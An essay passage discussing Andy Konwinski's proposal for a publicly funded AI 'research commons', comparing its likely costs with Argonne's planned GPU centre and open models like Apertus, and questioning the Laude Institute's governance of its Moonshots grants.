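In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, proposes something much larger, a "research commons" where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier without joining a private company. It would need computing power on the scale of the leading companies, access to their best models, well-paid staff, and money from governments, charities and industry. A dispute in June 2026 prompted the proposal. Anthropic had quietly weakened some of its model's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competitors, then reversed the policy after complaints. Konwinski objected that the company had thought the decision was its own to make.

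The essay gives no budget. Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions and concedes that a commons couldn't match the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. So far Konwinski has committed $100 million through the Laude Institute, a funder of computer science research (Heath, 2026, *The fight to keep AI research in the open*). For comparison, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants to build a shared centre with 100,000 GPUs. The first phase alone needs at least $6 billion of private money (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*), which is 60 times Konwinski's commitment.

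Interpretability researchers could manage with far less, because they don't usually need to train the model. At $3 an hour each, the 25 or so GPUs needed for an open model with a trillion weights would cost about $660,000 a year, and NDIF already hosts open models on a smaller scale. Training a large model in the open, with its data available for questions like the one about Claude's Russian answers, would cost more but perhaps not billions. argmin's *Public Intelligence* puts the cost of some strong Chinese models at under $10 million each, though such figures often leave out salaries and failed runs. It also argues that good data would be harder to get than computing power. Two Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre have already built Apertus, a model with open weights, data and training process. As Schneier points out in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, they didn't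 design it to compete with frontier models.

There are also doubts about who would run a commons. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines Moonshots, a Laude programme that gives research teams $250,000 each to compete for $10 million and is backed by $17.25 million of public money. The selection committee included senior people from Google and Microsoft. Bak-Coleman thought 13 of the academics on the committee were likely to apply, and eight of them were on teams that won something. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that anyone voted for their own team. The larger worry is that companies can influence a field without corrupting anyone, by backing honest researchers whose questions suit them. Konwinski also runs a venture capital firm, according to Observer's *Perplexity AI and Databricks Co-Founder Andy Konwinski Launches $100M A.I. Institute* (2025). Interpretability wasn't among the four subjects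 the institute announced for Moonshots.

A well-run commons would still ease universities' shortage of hardware and engineers, and researchers could publish what they found about its models. But to study the internals of Claude or ChatGPT, it would need Anthropic or OpenAI to contribute the weights or let its members run experiments on them. Konwinski's plan depends on companies being willing to contribute, and they have been least willing to provide this kind of access.
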